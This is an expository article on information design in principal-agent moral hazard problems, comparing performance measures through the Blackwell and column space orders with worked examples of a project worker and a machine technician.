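# Information design in principal-agent problems: comparing experiments by the agent payoffs they make feasible

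## Hidden actions, noisy signals and the contracting problem

A principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, pays another, the agent, to act for her but cannot see what he does. Owners hire managers, patients rely on doctors, and firms employ workers whose effort nobody can measure directly. Effort is a burden to the agent and mostly benefits the principal, so a fixed wage gives him no reason to work hard. Economists call this problem moral hazard. The principal's usual remedy is to tie the agent's pay to something both can observe, such as a sales figure, an audit result or a supervisor's score. Nearly every such measure is noisy, so a diligent worker can score worse than an idle one.

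Noise in a performance measure makes incentives more expensive. If pay rises with the measure, a risk-averse worker wants a higher average wage to accept the risk, and a worker whom the firm cannot fine will sometimes receive a bonus he did not earn. A firm with several possible measures would therefore like to know which one gets it the effort it wants at the lowest cost.

*Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) established when additional information improves on a contract based on the payoff alone. Firms also have to choose between measures when neither includes the other. For example, one accounting system might rate every project roughly, while another rates half of them more precisely and the rest not at all. The model in *Comparisons of Experiments in Moral Hazard Problems* (Xia, 2026) is general enough to compare such measures, and the notation here follows it with small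 changes.

### The model

The principal cares about a state, the true outcome that the agent's action influences, such as whether a project succeeds or whether a machine runs well, badly or not at all. There are N possible states. The agent privately picks an action a, which leads to a probability distribution m(a) over the states. The action has a cost C(a), measured in the agent's utility, and at least one action has zero cost. Xia assumes almost nothing else about C. The set of actions can be a few discrete choices, a scale of effort from 0 to 1, or every distribution over states.

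The principal's information is an experiment, a rule giving the probability of each observable realization in each state. With N states and M possible realizations, the experiment is an N × M matrix E whose entry in row n and column m is the probability of realization m when the true state is n. Every entry is therefore non-negative, and every row sums to one. If E is the identity matrix, the realization reveals the state exactly, and the model becomes the textbook one in which pay depends on the outcome itself. If all the rows of E are the same, the realization is independent of the state. According to Xia, separating the state from the signal is the only departure from classic moral hazard, and it lets an economist change the information while holding the underlying job fixed.

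Some economists, including Chen (2025) in *Ranking Statistical Experiments via the Linear Convex Order and the Lorenz Zonoid*, instead take the state to be the hidden action. Each row then gives the distribution of signals that one action produces, and an agent who mixes between actions mixes between rows. The matrix algebra is the same under either interpretation.

A contract is a list t of M payments, one for each realization. The agent values money through a utility function u(.), which is continuous, strictly increasing and concave, with u(0) = 0. A risk-neutral agent has u(t) = t. A risk-averse agent has a strictly concave u, so he prefers a sure payment to a gamble with the same average. The agent's total payoff is u(t) − C(a), which assumes that his action does not affect his attitude to risk. This assumption matters for comparing information. Xia cites a 1982 example of Gjesdal's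 in which the agent's attitude to risk depends on his action, and the principal can lower her costs by adding pure noise.

Four constraints can restrict the contract. Every problem has an incentive constraint, which requires the target action a0 to be the agent's best choice under the contract, and a participation constraint, which requires the contract to leave him at least as well off as his outside option. The other two are optional, and classes of agency problem differ largely in whether they apply. Limited liability requires that no payment be negative, which fits workers who have no wealth to forfeit or whom the law protects from fines. A payment cap sets an upper limit B on every payment. It is stricter than a limit on the average wage bill, since it rules out a huge bonus even when the bonus would almost never be paid.

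### The cheapest contract for a given action

Write m0 for m(a0), the distribution over states that the target action induces. The principal's expected payment is then m0 · Et: the matrix turns payments into an average payment for each state, and m0 weights the states. Her problem is

```
minimize    m0 · E t
over t

subject to  m0 · E u(t) − C(a0)  ≥  m(a) · E u(t) − C(a)   for every action a
            m0 · E u(t) − C(a0)  ≥  outside option
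            t ≥ 0     (with limited liability)
            t ≤ B     (with a payment cap)
```

Here u(t) is the list of utilities from the payments. The incentive constraint is a weak inequality because Xia lets an indifferent agent do what the principal prefers. If no contract meets the constraints, Xia sets the cost to infinity. This happens, for example, when E has identical rows and a0 is costly, because the agent's expected pay is then the same for every action, so he picks the free one.

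The benchmark is the first-best cost, which is what the principal would pay to implement a0 if she could contract on the action directly. She would then pay a flat wage just high enough to cover C(a0) and the outside option. This cost is the same under every experiment, so any difference between two experiments in the cost of implementing a0 is a difference in agency cost, the extra amount the principal pays because the action is hidden.

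The program above takes the target action as given. Grossman and Hart (1983), in *An Analysis of the Principal-Agent Problem*, justified this by splitting the principal's decision into two steps. For each action, she first finds the cheapest contract that gets the agent to take it. She then picks the action with the largest difference between its value to her and the cost of that contract.

Before this split, analysts mostly wrote the incentive constraint as a first-order condition, which requires only that a small change in effort leave the agent no better off. Mirrlees had shown that this is generally invalid. *The theory of contracts*, by Hart and Holmstrom, explains that an agent with no reason to adjust his effort slightly may still gain by jumping to a quite different level. Hart and Grossman kept the full set of comparisons and made the problem tractable by having the principal choose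 v = u(t), the list of utilities the agent receives, rather than the payments t. Each incentive comparison is then linear in v. Because u is concave, the payment needed to deliver a given utility is a convex function of that utility, so the expected payment is convex in v. The principal therefore minimizes a convex function under linear constraints, which is a convex program and far easier to solve and reason about than the original problem.

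The split also helps in comparing experiments. An action's value to the principal depends on the distribution over states that it induces, which the performance measure does not affect, so information matters only in the cheapest-contract step. If one experiment gives a cost no higher than another's for every action, the principal's best profit under it is at least as high, because she could choose the same action as under the other experiment and pay no more for it. The rest of the comparison can therefore focus on cost.

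### Garbling and the Blackwell order

Statisticians had a way of ranking experiments, based on garbling, decades before economists wrote down the contracting problem. Garbling means adding noise to an experiment's realizations without using the state. In matrix form, E' is a garbling of E if E' = EG for some matrix G with non-negative entries and rows that sum to one. Row m of G gives the probabilities that realization m becomes each possible new realization.

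For example, an inspection passes 90 per cent of good products and 20 per cent of bad ones. A clerk then mistakenly records a fifth of the passes as fails, but records all the fails correctly. The columns below are "pass" and "fail", and the rows of E are "good" and "bad".

```
E  =  | 0.9  0.1 |     G  =  | 0.8  0.2 |     EG  =  | 0.72  0.28 |
      | 0.2  0.8 |           | 0.0  1.0 |            | 0.16  0.84 |
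```

The clerk's records identify 84 per cent of the bad products, compared with 80 per cent for the inspection. They are still less informative, because the clerk worked from the inspection result and knew nothing else about the product. Anyone with the original results could simulate the clerk's errors with a random number generator, but no one could recover the original results from the records alone.

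One experiment ranks above another in the Blackwell order if the second is a garbling of the first. This ranking suits a lone decision maker, who sees a realization and then chooses among options whose payoffs depend on the state. If she has E, she can generate the noise herself and act on the result, which imitates whatever she would have done with the garbled experiment EG. So she can never do worse with E than with EG, whatever her options and prior beliefs.

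The converse is much less obvious. If E is at least as good as E' in every decision problem, then E' is a garbling of E. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, started from a definition due to Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman. For a given menu of actions, each experiment has a set of attainable losses, made up of every list of expected losses, one entry per state, that a statistician could attain by responding to the experiment in some way. One experiment is more informative than another if its set contains the other's for every menu of actions. Blackwell proved that garbling implies this inclusion, proved the converse for two states, and left the general case unresolved. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a new proof of the equivalence and extended it to experiments with infinitely many outcomes. Börgers (2023), in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance*,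 sets out the finite version in the matrix form used here.

Unlike Blackwell's statistician, a principal uses the signal only as a basis for payment. As Hart and Holmstrom point out, she infers nothing about the agent's action from it, because she designed the contract and already knows what he will do.

One direction of Blackwell's theorem still holds in the contracting problem. Garbling a measure never makes an action cheaper to implement, a result that Hart and Holmstrom credit to Grossman and Hart and to Gjesdal. Suppose a contract implements a0 under EG. A principal who has E can draw the noise herself after each realization and pay what that contract prescribes. The agent then faces the same odds of each payment in every state, so he takes the same action. If he is risk averse, she can usually pay less by replacing each random payment with the sure payment he values equally. The sure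 payment is no larger than the average of the random one, and it stays within any floor or cap that the old payments respected.

The argument does not prove the converse, that if one experiment is at least as cheap as another in every agency problem, the other must be a garbling of it. In *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), Holmstrom remarked that whether this necessary part of Blackwell's theorem holds for agency was "still an open question". There was reason to doubt it, because Blackwell's order requires superiority in every decision problem, whereas a principal uses her information in one particular way. Chen, citing work by Kim from 1995, calls the order overly demanding for that reason. If the doubt is right, some pairs of experiments that Blackwell's order leaves unranked can be ranked for anyone who wants to induce effort.

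### A running example

Xia illustrates the comparison with a firm that hires a worker for a project, which can turn out left or right. The worker chooses an effort level a between 0 and 1, which is the probability that the project turns out right, and his effort cost is a². The firm wants a = 1, so m0 puts all its weight on the right. The firm does not observe how the project turned out, perhaps because it runs too many projects to follow each one, and it chooses among three performance measures.

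| Measure | Probabilities if the state is left | Probabilities if the state is right |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | L 0.7, R 0.3 | L 0.3, R 0.7 |
| E2 | L 0.4, N 0.5, R 0.1 | L 0.1, N 0.5, R 0.4 |
| E3 | strong L 0.4, weak L 0.3, weak R 0.2, strong R 0.1 | strong L 0.1, weak L 0.2, weak R 0.3, strong R 0.4 |

E1 always produces a verdict, which is correct 70 per cent of the time. E2 produces a blank result, N, with probability one half in each state. Otherwise it produces a verdict that is correct 80 per cent of the time. E3 always produces a verdict, which is equally likely to be marked strong or weak. Strong verdicts are correct 80 per cent of the time and weak ones 60 per cent.

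E3 ranks above E1 and E2 in the Blackwell order. Merging its two weak realizations into a single blank gives E2, since 0.3 + 0.2 and 0.2 + 0.3 are both 0.5. Ignoring the strength of the verdict, so that strong L and weak L both count as L, gives E1. If E3 were free, a firm would therefore never pay more with it than with E1 or E2.

E1 and E2 are not ranked, because neither can be produced from the other. To produce E1 from E2, the firm would need a rule that reports L with some probability after each realization of E2. Under E1, the probability of L is 0.4 higher when the state is left than when it is right. Under E2, the blank is equally likely in both states, and the probabilities of L and R each differ by 0.3 between states. The rule's probability of reporting L would therefore have to be 0.4/0.3 higher after L than after R, which is impossible because two probabilities cannot differ by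 more than one. E2 cannot be produced from E1 either, because matching the R column of E2 would require reporting R after L with probability −0.125.

A lone decision maker would also prefer E1 in some problems and E2 in others. If left and right are equally likely beforehand and she has to guess which it is, she is right 70 per cent of the time with E1 but only 65 per cent with E2, because half the time E2 leaves her to toss a coin. In a second problem, she can take a bet on right that pays 1 if she wins and loses her 3 otherwise, so it is worth taking only if she is more than 75 per cent sure. With E1 she is never more than 70 per cent sure, so she never bets. With E2 an R makes her 80 per cent sure, and the option to bet is worth 0.05 on average.

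The firm knows that if the worker chooses a = 1, the project will end up on the right, and that E1 will still show L three times in ten. Its choice between E1 and E2 depends on the pay schemes each allows. Xia begins by observing that a pay scheme affects the worker's effort only through the expected utility it gives him in each state.

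## Why only the agent's expected utility in each state matters

After realization m the principal pays t_m, which gives the agent utility v_m = u(t_m). Weighted by the probabilities in row n of E, his expected utility from pay in state n is

```
x_n  =  E_n1 v_1  +  E_n2 v_2  +  ...  +  E_nM v_M
```

or, for all the states together, x = Ev. This list is his state-dependent utility, and it has one entry per state, however many realizations the experiment has.

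The agent's action sets the odds of the states. His expected payoff from action a is m(a) · x − C(a), which contains the contract and the experiment only through x. The two constraints that every contract must meet become

```
(m0 − m(a)) · x  ≥  C(a0) − C(a)       for every action a     (incentive)
m0 · x           ≥  C(a0) + outside option                    (participation)
```

The first line requires that a0, compared with any other action, raise the agent's expected utility from pay by at least as much as it raises the agent's cost. E appears in neither line, so two contracts with the same x induce the same action and leave the agent equally well off, even if they use different experiments and pay quite different amounts.

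In the example of the firm and its project, x has two entries, x_left and x_right. A worker who chooses effort a gets (1 − a) x_left + a x_right − a². A little more effort raises his expected utility from pay at the rate x_right − x_left and his cost at the rate 2a. Since effort cannot exceed 1, he chooses a = 1 if and only if x_right − x_left is at least 2. If his outside option is zero, participation at a = 1 also requires x_right to be at least 1. To get an effort of 0.6, the firm would need x_right − x_left to be exactly 1.2, since a larger difference would make him work harder.

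These requirements are the same for E1, E2, E3 or any other measure, but the measures differ in how the firm can meet them. Under E1, a bonus worth b units of utility, paid after R, adds 0.7b to the agent's expected utility in the right state and 0.3b in the left one, so b must be at least 5. Under E2 the gap between the states is only 0.3b, so b must be at least 20/3. A payment after E2's blank result adds the same amount in both states, so it doesn't change the gap.

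Suppose the firm uses E1 and delivers utility 5 after R and nothing after L. Then x = (1.5, 3.5). It can deliver exactly the same x under E2, with 20/3 after R, 5/3 after the blank and nothing after L:

```
left:    0.5 × 5/3  +  0.1 × 20/3  =  1.5
right:   0.5 × 5/3  +  0.4 × 20/3  =  3.5
```

A worker whose project ends up on the right has a 30 per cent chance of getting nothing under E1 and a 10 per cent chance under E2. Since the amounts are already in units of utility, only their average matters to him, and he chooses the same effort under both schemes.

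### Jobs in which the agent chooses the whole distribution

For many jobs, a wide range of x induces the same action. When effort varies along a single scale, the agent's only small deviations are to work slightly more or slightly less, which gives one equation in x. With three states, the solutions to this equation form a plane, although the need to deter larger deviations may rule out some of them.

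*Flexible Moral Hazard Problems* (Georgiadis, Ravid and Szentes, 2024) studies the opposite extreme, in which the agent can choose any distribution over outcomes at a smooth, convex cost. Assuming convexity loses no generality, because an agent who can randomize between two distributions can obtain their mixture at the average of the two costs. In this setting, the target distribution determines x almost completely.

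Suppose the target m0 gives every state some probability, and let c_n be the marginal cost of making state n more likely. The agent can move a sliver of probability from state i to state j. Per unit moved, he gains x_j − x_i in utility from pay and incurs an extra cost of c_j − c_i. If the gain were larger than the cost he would make the move. If it were smaller he would move probability the other way, which he can do because both states start with some. He leaves m0 alone only if the two are equal for every pair of states, and so

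```
x  =  c  +  k (1, 1, ..., 1)       for some number k
```

This first-order condition is also sufficient. Switching from m0 to any other distribution m' changes the agent's expected utility from pay by (m' − m0) · x. The constant k drops out because both distributions sum to one, leaving (m' − m0) · c. A convex function lies above its tangents, so the cost rises by at least that much. No deviation, however large, makes the agent better off, so this argument avoids the weakness of the older first-order approach.

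Suppose a machine may not run, run badly or run well, and the technician's cost is half the square of (probability of badly + 2 × probability of well). This is a simple case of a family of cost functions that Georgiadis and colleagues use as an example. If the owner wants probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, the sum in brackets is 1.2 and the marginal costs of the three probabilities are 0, 1.2 and 2.4. The technician chooses this distribution only if his expected utility from pay is 1.2 higher when the machine runs badly than when it does not run, and another 1.2 higher when it runs well. If an inspection cannot tell "badly" from "well", his expected utility is the same in both states, so no bonus scheme based on that inspection can induce this distribution.

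If the target gives a state zero probability, x may fall below c + k in that state, because the agent cannot make it any less likely. In every other state, x must still equal c + k. The firm's project is an example, since a = 1 rules out left. The marginal costs there are 0 for left and 2 for right, so x_right = 2 + k and x_left can be anything up to k. The gap between them is therefore at least 2, as before.

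The principal can shift the agent's expected utility by the same constant k in every state with any experiment, even an uninformative one. She adds k to the utility she gives the agent after every realization, and expected utility changes by k in every state because every row of E sums to one. Only the limits on payments restrict this shift, since a floor limits how far she can lower k and a cap limits how far she can raise it.

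Changing k affects how much the agent earns but not the agent's incentives, so the principal wants k as low as the other constraints permit. In the model of Georgiadis and colleagues, the binding constraint is limited liability, so the cheapest contract has the smallest k at which no wage is negative. A similar constant appears in *Flexible Moral Hazard Problems with Adverse Selection* (2025), where it equals zero in the optimal contract because it doesn't affect the distribution the agent chooses.

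From this, Georgiadis and colleagues conclude that optimal wages reimburse the agent for the marginal cost of each outcome, rather than rewarding outcomes for being informative about effort as in Holmstrom's model. Comparing experiments still matters when the principal has only a noisy measure. Their principal pays on the outcome itself, so E is the identity matrix, x equals v, and every x is available to her. A principal with a noisy measure has to find a v for which Ev = c + k(1, ..., 1), and there may be no such v, or many that differ in cost.

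Xia also uses flexible problems as test cases. Suppose one experiment can produce some x that another cannot match, even after adding a constant. Xia constructs a flexible job whose marginal costs at the target equal x, so only the first experiment can implement the target. Inclusion of feasible sets is therefore necessary, as well as sufficient, for one experiment to be better in every problem of a class.

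### Why a larger feasible set helps, and where the argument stops

The feasible set of an experiment contains every x that some permitted contract can produce with it. Suppose the feasible set of E contains that of E', and the principal has a contract under E' that implements a0. That contract gives the agent some x, and by assumption another permitted contract gives him the same x under E. He faces the same choice as before, so he takes a0 and earns the same expected payoff. The principal can therefore implement with E every action she can implement with E'. The argument assumes nothing about the job, so it covers both a discrete choice between working and shirking and a flexible problem.

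If the agent is risk neutral, utility equals money, so the principal's expected payment m0 · Et equals m0 · x and depends only on x. Any x that is feasible under two experiments therefore has the same expected cost under both, and the principal with the larger feasible set never pays more. She may pay less if the larger set contains a cheaper x.

That equality fails for a risk-averse agent. If h(v) is the payment that gives him utility v, the expected wage bill is m0 · E h(v). Because h is convex, the wage bill depends on the spread of utilities across realizations as well as their average, so two contracts with the same x can have different costs.

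The two schemes from the firm's example, both with x = (1.5, 3.5), illustrate this. Give the worker the utility function u(t) = √t, so that delivering utility v costs v². The project ends up on the right, and the expected payments are

```
E1:   0.7 × 5²                         =  17.5
E2:   0.4 × (20/3)²  +  0.5 × (5/3)²   ≈  19.2
```

No other contract under E2 delivers this x for less, yet E2 has the larger feasible set when payments cannot be negative. A principal who copied x from E1 to E2 would get the same effort from the worker at a higher cost. Chen calls this copying step expectation matching, and notes that it preserves the incentive and participation constraints but does not guarantee a lower cost when the two parties differ in their attitudes to risk. Chen and Xia both avoid this problem with a separate proof, which applies to feasible sets built from payments with both a floor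 and a ceiling.

### Outcomes or actions as states

So far the state has been an outcome of the work, as in Xia, and the signal has depended on the agent's action only through that outcome. In Chen, which takes its formulation from Grossman and Hart, the state is the hidden action itself. Each entry of x is then the agent's expected utility from pay if he takes the corresponding action, and the incentive constraint for a single target action, here work, reduces to x_work − C(work) ≥ x_shirk − C(shirk).

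We get from the first version to the second by multiplying matrices. Suppose a worker makes a good product 80 per cent of the time if he works and 30 per cent if he shirks, and his products go through the inspection from the garbling example.

```
         good  bad              pass  fail               pass  fail
work   | 0.8   0.2 |   good   | 0.9   0.1 |    work   | 0.76  0.24 |
shirk  | 0.3   0.7 |   bad    | 0.2   0.8 |    shirk  | 0.41  0.59 |

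       the job       ×       the inspection   =    signals by action
```

The matrix on the right combines the job and the inspection, so it changes whenever the job does, while the middle matrix describes only the inspection. If one inspection's feasible set contains another's when the states are outcomes, it also does when the states are actions, whatever the job, because multiplying both sets by the same job matrix preserves the inclusion. The reverse need not hold, because a ranking by action may be specific to one job whose available actions never expose a weakness of the better-ranked inspection.

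Treating actions as states has the advantage of covering signals about the action that do not come through the outcome. For example, a camera on the factory floor records whether the worker is at his bench but reveals nothing more about the product. To capture this signal when outcomes are the states, one would have to expand the state to include his presence.

Chen lets the agent mix actions, for instance by working on some days and shirking on others. A mixed action is a probability distribution over actions and corresponds to m(a) in the formulas above. Because the agent can randomize, Chen can assume a convex cost without loss of generality. Xia's version is more general here because it also allows an effort scale with a nonconvex cost function.

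The early agency literature uses "state" in yet another sense, where the "state of nature" is a random event outside the agent's control, such as the weather, that combines with his action to determine the payoff. Holmstrom describes how Mirrlees dropped this variable and worked directly with the distribution of the payoff under each action. The list m(a) derives from that approach. Holmstrom observes that one can always translate states of nature into Mirrlees's distributions, but not always the reverse.

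### When the action changes the agent's attitude to risk

The reduction to x depends on writing the agent's payoff as u(t) − C(a), which Holmstrom assumed in 1979. The same u then applies to pay whatever the agent does, so one list v describes his gains from the contract. If working changed his preferences over gambles for money, he would have one list for work and another for shirking, and no single x would determine his choice.

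*Information and Incentives* (Gjesdal, 1982) gives a counterexample for such preferences. In Xia's account, the principal has no information, and a random payment leaves both parties better off. A simple example with made-up numbers works the same way. An agent who works gets utility t − 1 from pay t, so he is risk neutral and bears an effort cost of 1. If he shirks, he gets √t, so he is risk averse and bears no cost. The principal sees no signal, and the outside option is zero.

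With constant pay t, the agent works only if t − 1 ≥ √t, which requires t to be at least 2.62. Suppose the principal instead tosses a coin and pays either 0 or 4. If the agent works, he expects 2 − 1 = 1. If he shirks, he expects half of √4, which is also 1. He is indifferent, so by the usual convention he works, and the expected wage is 2. Tying pay to an uninformative coin toss therefore lowers the expected wage by almost a quarter.

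The coin makes shirking less attractive, because a worker values the gamble at its average of 2 while a shirker values it no more than a sure payment of 1. Longer odds lower the expected cost further. If the principal pays 100 with probability 1/90 and nothing otherwise, the agent is again indifferent, and the expected cost is 1.11. As the prize grows, the cost falls towards 1, the first-best cost.

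Both parties can gain from the coin toss if work is worth between 2 and 2.62 to the principal. Suppose it is worth 2.4 and shirking is worth nothing. With constant pay, the principal would not induce work and would pay zero, so both would get zero. With the coin toss, she makes 0.4 on average and the agent's payoff is 1.

The example also shows which step fails in the earlier argument that garbling never makes an action cheaper. The principal can still draw the noise herself, but she can no longer replace each gamble with a sure payment the agent values equally, because that payment would have to be 2 if he works and 1 if he shirks. A principal who can make only deterministic payments may therefore prefer the noisier measure, so Blackwell's order no longer ranks experiments correctly for her.

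Xia rules this out without assuming full separability, requiring only that the agent rank gambles over money the same way whatever action he takes, a property called risk independence. Keeney showed in 1973 that this property holds exactly when the payoff has the form H(a) + K(a)u(t), with K(a) positive. The agent's expected payoff from action a is then H(a) + K(a) (m(a) · x), so x is still all he needs to know about the contract. Chen keeps the additive form for the agent and also assumes it for the principal, whose loss from a payment must not depend on the action.

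Risk independence can easily fail when the agent pays for his effort in cash, like a contractor who buys his own materials. His utility is then a function of t − C(a). Exponential utility still has the required form, because −exp(−γ(t − C(a))), where γ measures his risk aversion, equals exp(γC(a)) times −exp(−γt). But a contractor with utility √(t − C(a)) becomes more risk-averse as he spends more on the job, so he may choose differently under two contracts that give the same expected √t in every state.

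## Unrestricted payments: which actions can be implemented at all

Suppose that nothing limits the payments, so the principal can fine the agent as heavily and reward him as generously as she likes. She can then choose any list of utilities v, and the feasible set of an experiment E is

```
Col E  =  { E v :  v is any list of M numbers }
```

The state-dependent utilities that the principal can give the agent form the column space of E. Each column of E is the state-dependent utility that the agent gets if the principal pays one unit of utility after that realization and nothing otherwise. She can combine the columns with any weights, including negative ones. The column space always contains the vector (1, ..., 1), because she can pay one unit after every realization.

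The definition relies on Xia's assumption that the agent's utility from money is unbounded. An agent with utility 1 − exp(−t) gets less than one unit of utility from any payment, however large. If the incentives require a ten-unit gap in utility between two realizations, the principal can create it only with a severe punishment, and the agent may turn the job down.

### Two inspections of one machine

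Take the technician from the earlier example, whose machine may not run, run badly or run well, and whose cost is half the square of (probability of badly + 2 × probability of well). The owner now wants probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The sum in brackets is 1, so the marginal costs of the three states are 0, 1 and 2, and she needs a contract with x = (k, 1 + k, 2 + k) for some k. She can choose between two inspections, F and H:

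```
                 off   on                 fail  pass
not running     | 1     0 |              | 0.6   0.4 |
badly       F = | 0     1 |          H = | 0.5   0.5 |
well            | 0     1 |              | 0.4   0.6 |
```

F shows without error whether the machine runs but gives no information about how well it runs, so it generates only vectors of the form (a, b, b). H is a noisy test of quality. Its middle row is the average of the other two, so it generates only vectors whose middle entry is the average of the other two.

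So only H can implement this target. If the technician gets ten more units of utility after a pass than after a fail under H, his expected utility is 1 higher when the machine runs badly than when it does not run, and another 1 higher when it runs well. Payments based on F cannot reward running well over running badly, because F does not distinguish the two.

At another target, or in another job, the marginal costs might be (0, 2, 2). F can implement the target by giving the technician two units of utility after "on". H cannot implement it, because 2 is not the average of 0 and 2. The technician could replace a safe repair, after which the machine runs badly, with a risky one that is equally likely to leave it not running or running well. The risky repair saves him 1 at the margin, and the machine passes H half the time either way.

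In both cases the inspection fails because the technician can change the distribution over states without changing the odds of any realization. Let d list the gains and losses in probability from such an undetectable change. Then d · Ev = 0 for every v, so no contract based on E makes his expected pay respond to d. If the target gives every state positive probability, he can move a little in the direction of d or in the opposite direction, and one of the two saves him effort unless d · c = 0, where c is the list of marginal costs. By a standard result in linear algebra, c lies in the column space of E exactly when d · c = 0 for every undetectable d. The column space of one experiment therefore contains that of another exactly when every change that is undetectable under the first is also undetectable under the second.

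### The column space order

An experiment E ranks above E' in the column space order if Col E contains Col E'. F and H are unranked because each generates vectors the other cannot. By Xia's theorem, E ranks above E' if and only if a principal with E can implement every action she could implement with E', whatever the set of actions, the agent's utility function and his cost function.

One direction is the argument about larger feasible sets from the previous section, applied to column spaces.

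For the other direction, Xia uses the kind of flexible job mentioned in that section. Its target m0 gives every state some probability, and the marginal costs there equal a vector x that E' can generate and E cannot. One such job uses a cost known as relative entropy:

```
C(m)  =  m_1 ln(m_1 / f_1)  +  ...  +  m_N ln(m_N / f_N)
```

Here f is the distribution the agent produces at zero cost, and the cost grows as m moves away from it. The marginal cost of state n is ln(m_n / f_n) + 1. If f_n is proportional to m0_n exp(−x_n), the marginal cost of state n at m0 is x_n plus a constant.

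To implement m0, the principal has to generate x + k(1, ..., 1) for some k. With E' she can set k = 0, but with E no k works. Col E contains (1, ..., 1), so if it contained x + k(1, ..., 1), it would also contain x, which it does not. So E' can implement m0 and E cannot, which proves that inclusion is necessary.

This half of the theorem shows only that E does worse in some job. In a particular job, E may do no worse. Suppose the technician can only choose between a thorough service, with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and a quick one, with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The thorough service raises the probability of "on" from 0.6 to 0.9 and the probability of a pass from 0.48 to 0.55. If it costs him 0.21 more, a bonus of 0.7 units after "on" or 3 units after a pass is enough. The limits of F and H matter when he has more actions to choose from.

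The theorem does not depend on risk aversion. Xia extends it to any continuous, strictly increasing and unbounded utility functions for the principal and agent, including risk-loving ones, provided the principal can pay with lotteries.

### Why noise often does no harm

An equivalent condition is that E' = EG for some matrix G, whose entries can be any real numbers. In the Blackwell order, each row of G must be a probability distribution, because G describes noise that could be added to the signal from E. Here G only converts a contract under E' into one under E. If v' lists the utilities under E', then v = Gv' gives the agent the same x under E, since Ev = EGv' = E'v'.

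In the firm's example, E1 is not a garbling of E2, because the firm would have to report L with a probability above one. As a recipe for payments, though, the same calculation makes sense. Wherever the contract under E1 delivers v_L after L and v_R after R, the firm can use E2 as follows:

| Realization of E2 | Utility to deliver |
|---|---|
| L | 7/6 of v_L minus 1/6 of v_R |
| N | half of v_L plus half of v_R |
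| R | 7/6 of v_R minus 1/6 of v_L |

With v_L = 0 and v_R = 5, these are −5/6, 5/2 and 35/6, and the worker again gets x = (1.5, 3.5).

A principal can often undo a garbling in the same way. The clerk in the earlier example recorded a fifth of all passes as fails. If the contract based on the original inspection paid 10 for a pass, the principal can pay 12.5 for a recorded pass. The worker expects 0.72 × 12.5 = 9 from a good product and 0.16 × 12.5 = 2 from a bad one, as before.

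Azrieli, Chambers and colleagues (2025) introduced this order in *Elicitability* to compare data for rewarding an expert's honest reports. They relate it to Blackwell's order by proving that E ranks above E' in the column space order if and only if some noisy version of E' is a garbling of E. In a noisy version, there is a fixed probability, below one, that the realization of E' is replaced with one drawn uniformly at random. The result holds because one can always choose G so that its rows sum to one, although some entries may be negative. Averaging G with enough uniform noise makes every entry positive, which turns it into a garbling.

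Some noise destroys incentives. Azrieli and colleagues give the example of a yes-or-no trial that shows the true result half the time and the opposite result otherwise. Yes and no are then equally likely in every state, so no rescaling of payments can restore any incentive.

The order can also be stated in terms of beliefs: E ranks above E' exactly when the affine hull of its posteriors contains the affine hull of the posteriors from E'. A posterior gives the probability of each state after a realization, updated by Bayes' rule from a prior that is the same for both experiments. The affine hull of a set of posteriors contains all their weighted averages, with weights that sum to one but may be negative. For two posteriors, it is the whole line through them.

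With equal prior probabilities, F leads to the belief (1, 0, 0) after "off" and (0, 1/2, 1/2) after "on". The line through these two beliefs contains the beliefs in which "badly" and "well" are equally likely. H leads to (0.4, 0.33, 0.27) after a fail and (0.27, 0.33, 0.4) after a pass, and the probability of "badly" is one third everywhere on the line through them. The two lines cross only at the prior, so neither contains the other.

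The two tests agree because each posterior is a column of the experiment, weighted by the prior and rescaled to sum to one. Xia shows that checking one prior is enough if it gives every state positive probability. The order therefore depends only on the directions in which an experiment can move beliefs, not on how far or how often it moves them.

### When a signal can implement everything

If no row of E is a linear combination of the others, E has full row rank, and its column space contains every vector with N entries. The principal can then generate any x, so she can implement every action that she could implement if she saw the state itself. This holds however noisy the experiment is, as long as E has full row rank. For example, a three-way report on the machine might be accurate 1 per cent of the time and otherwise pick one of the three states at random. Its matrix has full row rank,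 and utilities of −99, 1 and 101 after "not running", "badly" and "well" give the technician x = (0, 1, 2).

Xia (2025), in *Expert Incentives under Partially Contractible States*, proves a parallel result for an agent who learns about the state instead of influencing it. Full row rank also means that an observer with unlimited draws from the experiment could work out any distribution over states, so every change in that distribution is detectable.

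With two states, any informative signal has full row rank, because both rows sum to one and so are proportional only if they are identical. The column space order therefore ranks E1, E2 and E3 equally, and the firm can implement a = 1 even with a measure that is right 51 per cent of the time. The worker's expected utilities in the two states would then differ by only 0.02 of the bonus, so the bonus would have to be worth at least 100 units. Informative experiments can differ in which actions they implement only when there are three or more states.

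A measure with fewer realizations than states cannot have full row rank, so a single pass-or-fail test is not enough for the machine, which has three states. Repeating the test can help. Under H the probability of a pass is 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6, depending on the state. With two independent tests, the owner can reward two passes differently from one, so the technician's expected utility can be any quadratic function of the pass probability, and a quadratic can match any three values at these probabilities. To generate (0, 2, 2), which is impossible with one test, she delivers −28 units after no passes, 27 after one and −18 after two. The technician does best when he passes exactly once, so the risky repair no longer appeals to him.

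Azrieli and colleagues prove that N − 1 independent observations suffice for N states if no two rows of the experiment are equal. Repeating F does not help, because its rows for "badly" and "well" are identical.

Even a principal who sees the state cannot implement every action. Suppose a worker can choose a success probability of 0, 0.5 or 1, at a cost of 0, 3 or 4. No contract makes 0.5 his best choice. Tossing a coin between the two extremes also succeeds half the time but costs him only 2 on average, so under any contract at least one extreme is better for him than 0.5. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) presents Hermalin and Katz's general rule that, with finitely many actions, the principal can implement an action if and only if no mixture of the others produces the same distribution over outcomes at a lower average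 cost. If she pays on a noisy signal, the same rule applies to the distribution over signal realizations. A coarse signal makes more mixtures match the target's distribution, so it rules out more actions.

The proof treats finding the cheapest contract for an action as a linear program, which has no feasible solution exactly when its dual, a companion maximization problem, has no upper limit. If a mixture of actions produces the same distribution and costs the agent less, the dual's value can be increased without limit, so no contract implements the action.

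Flexible jobs largely avoid this difficulty, because the agent's cost already reflects his lowest-cost way of mixing. Georgiadis and colleagues prove that a principal who can base pay on the outcome can implement every distribution if the cost is smooth. Without smoothness, she can still implement distributions arbitrarily close to any given one.

### What implementable actions cost

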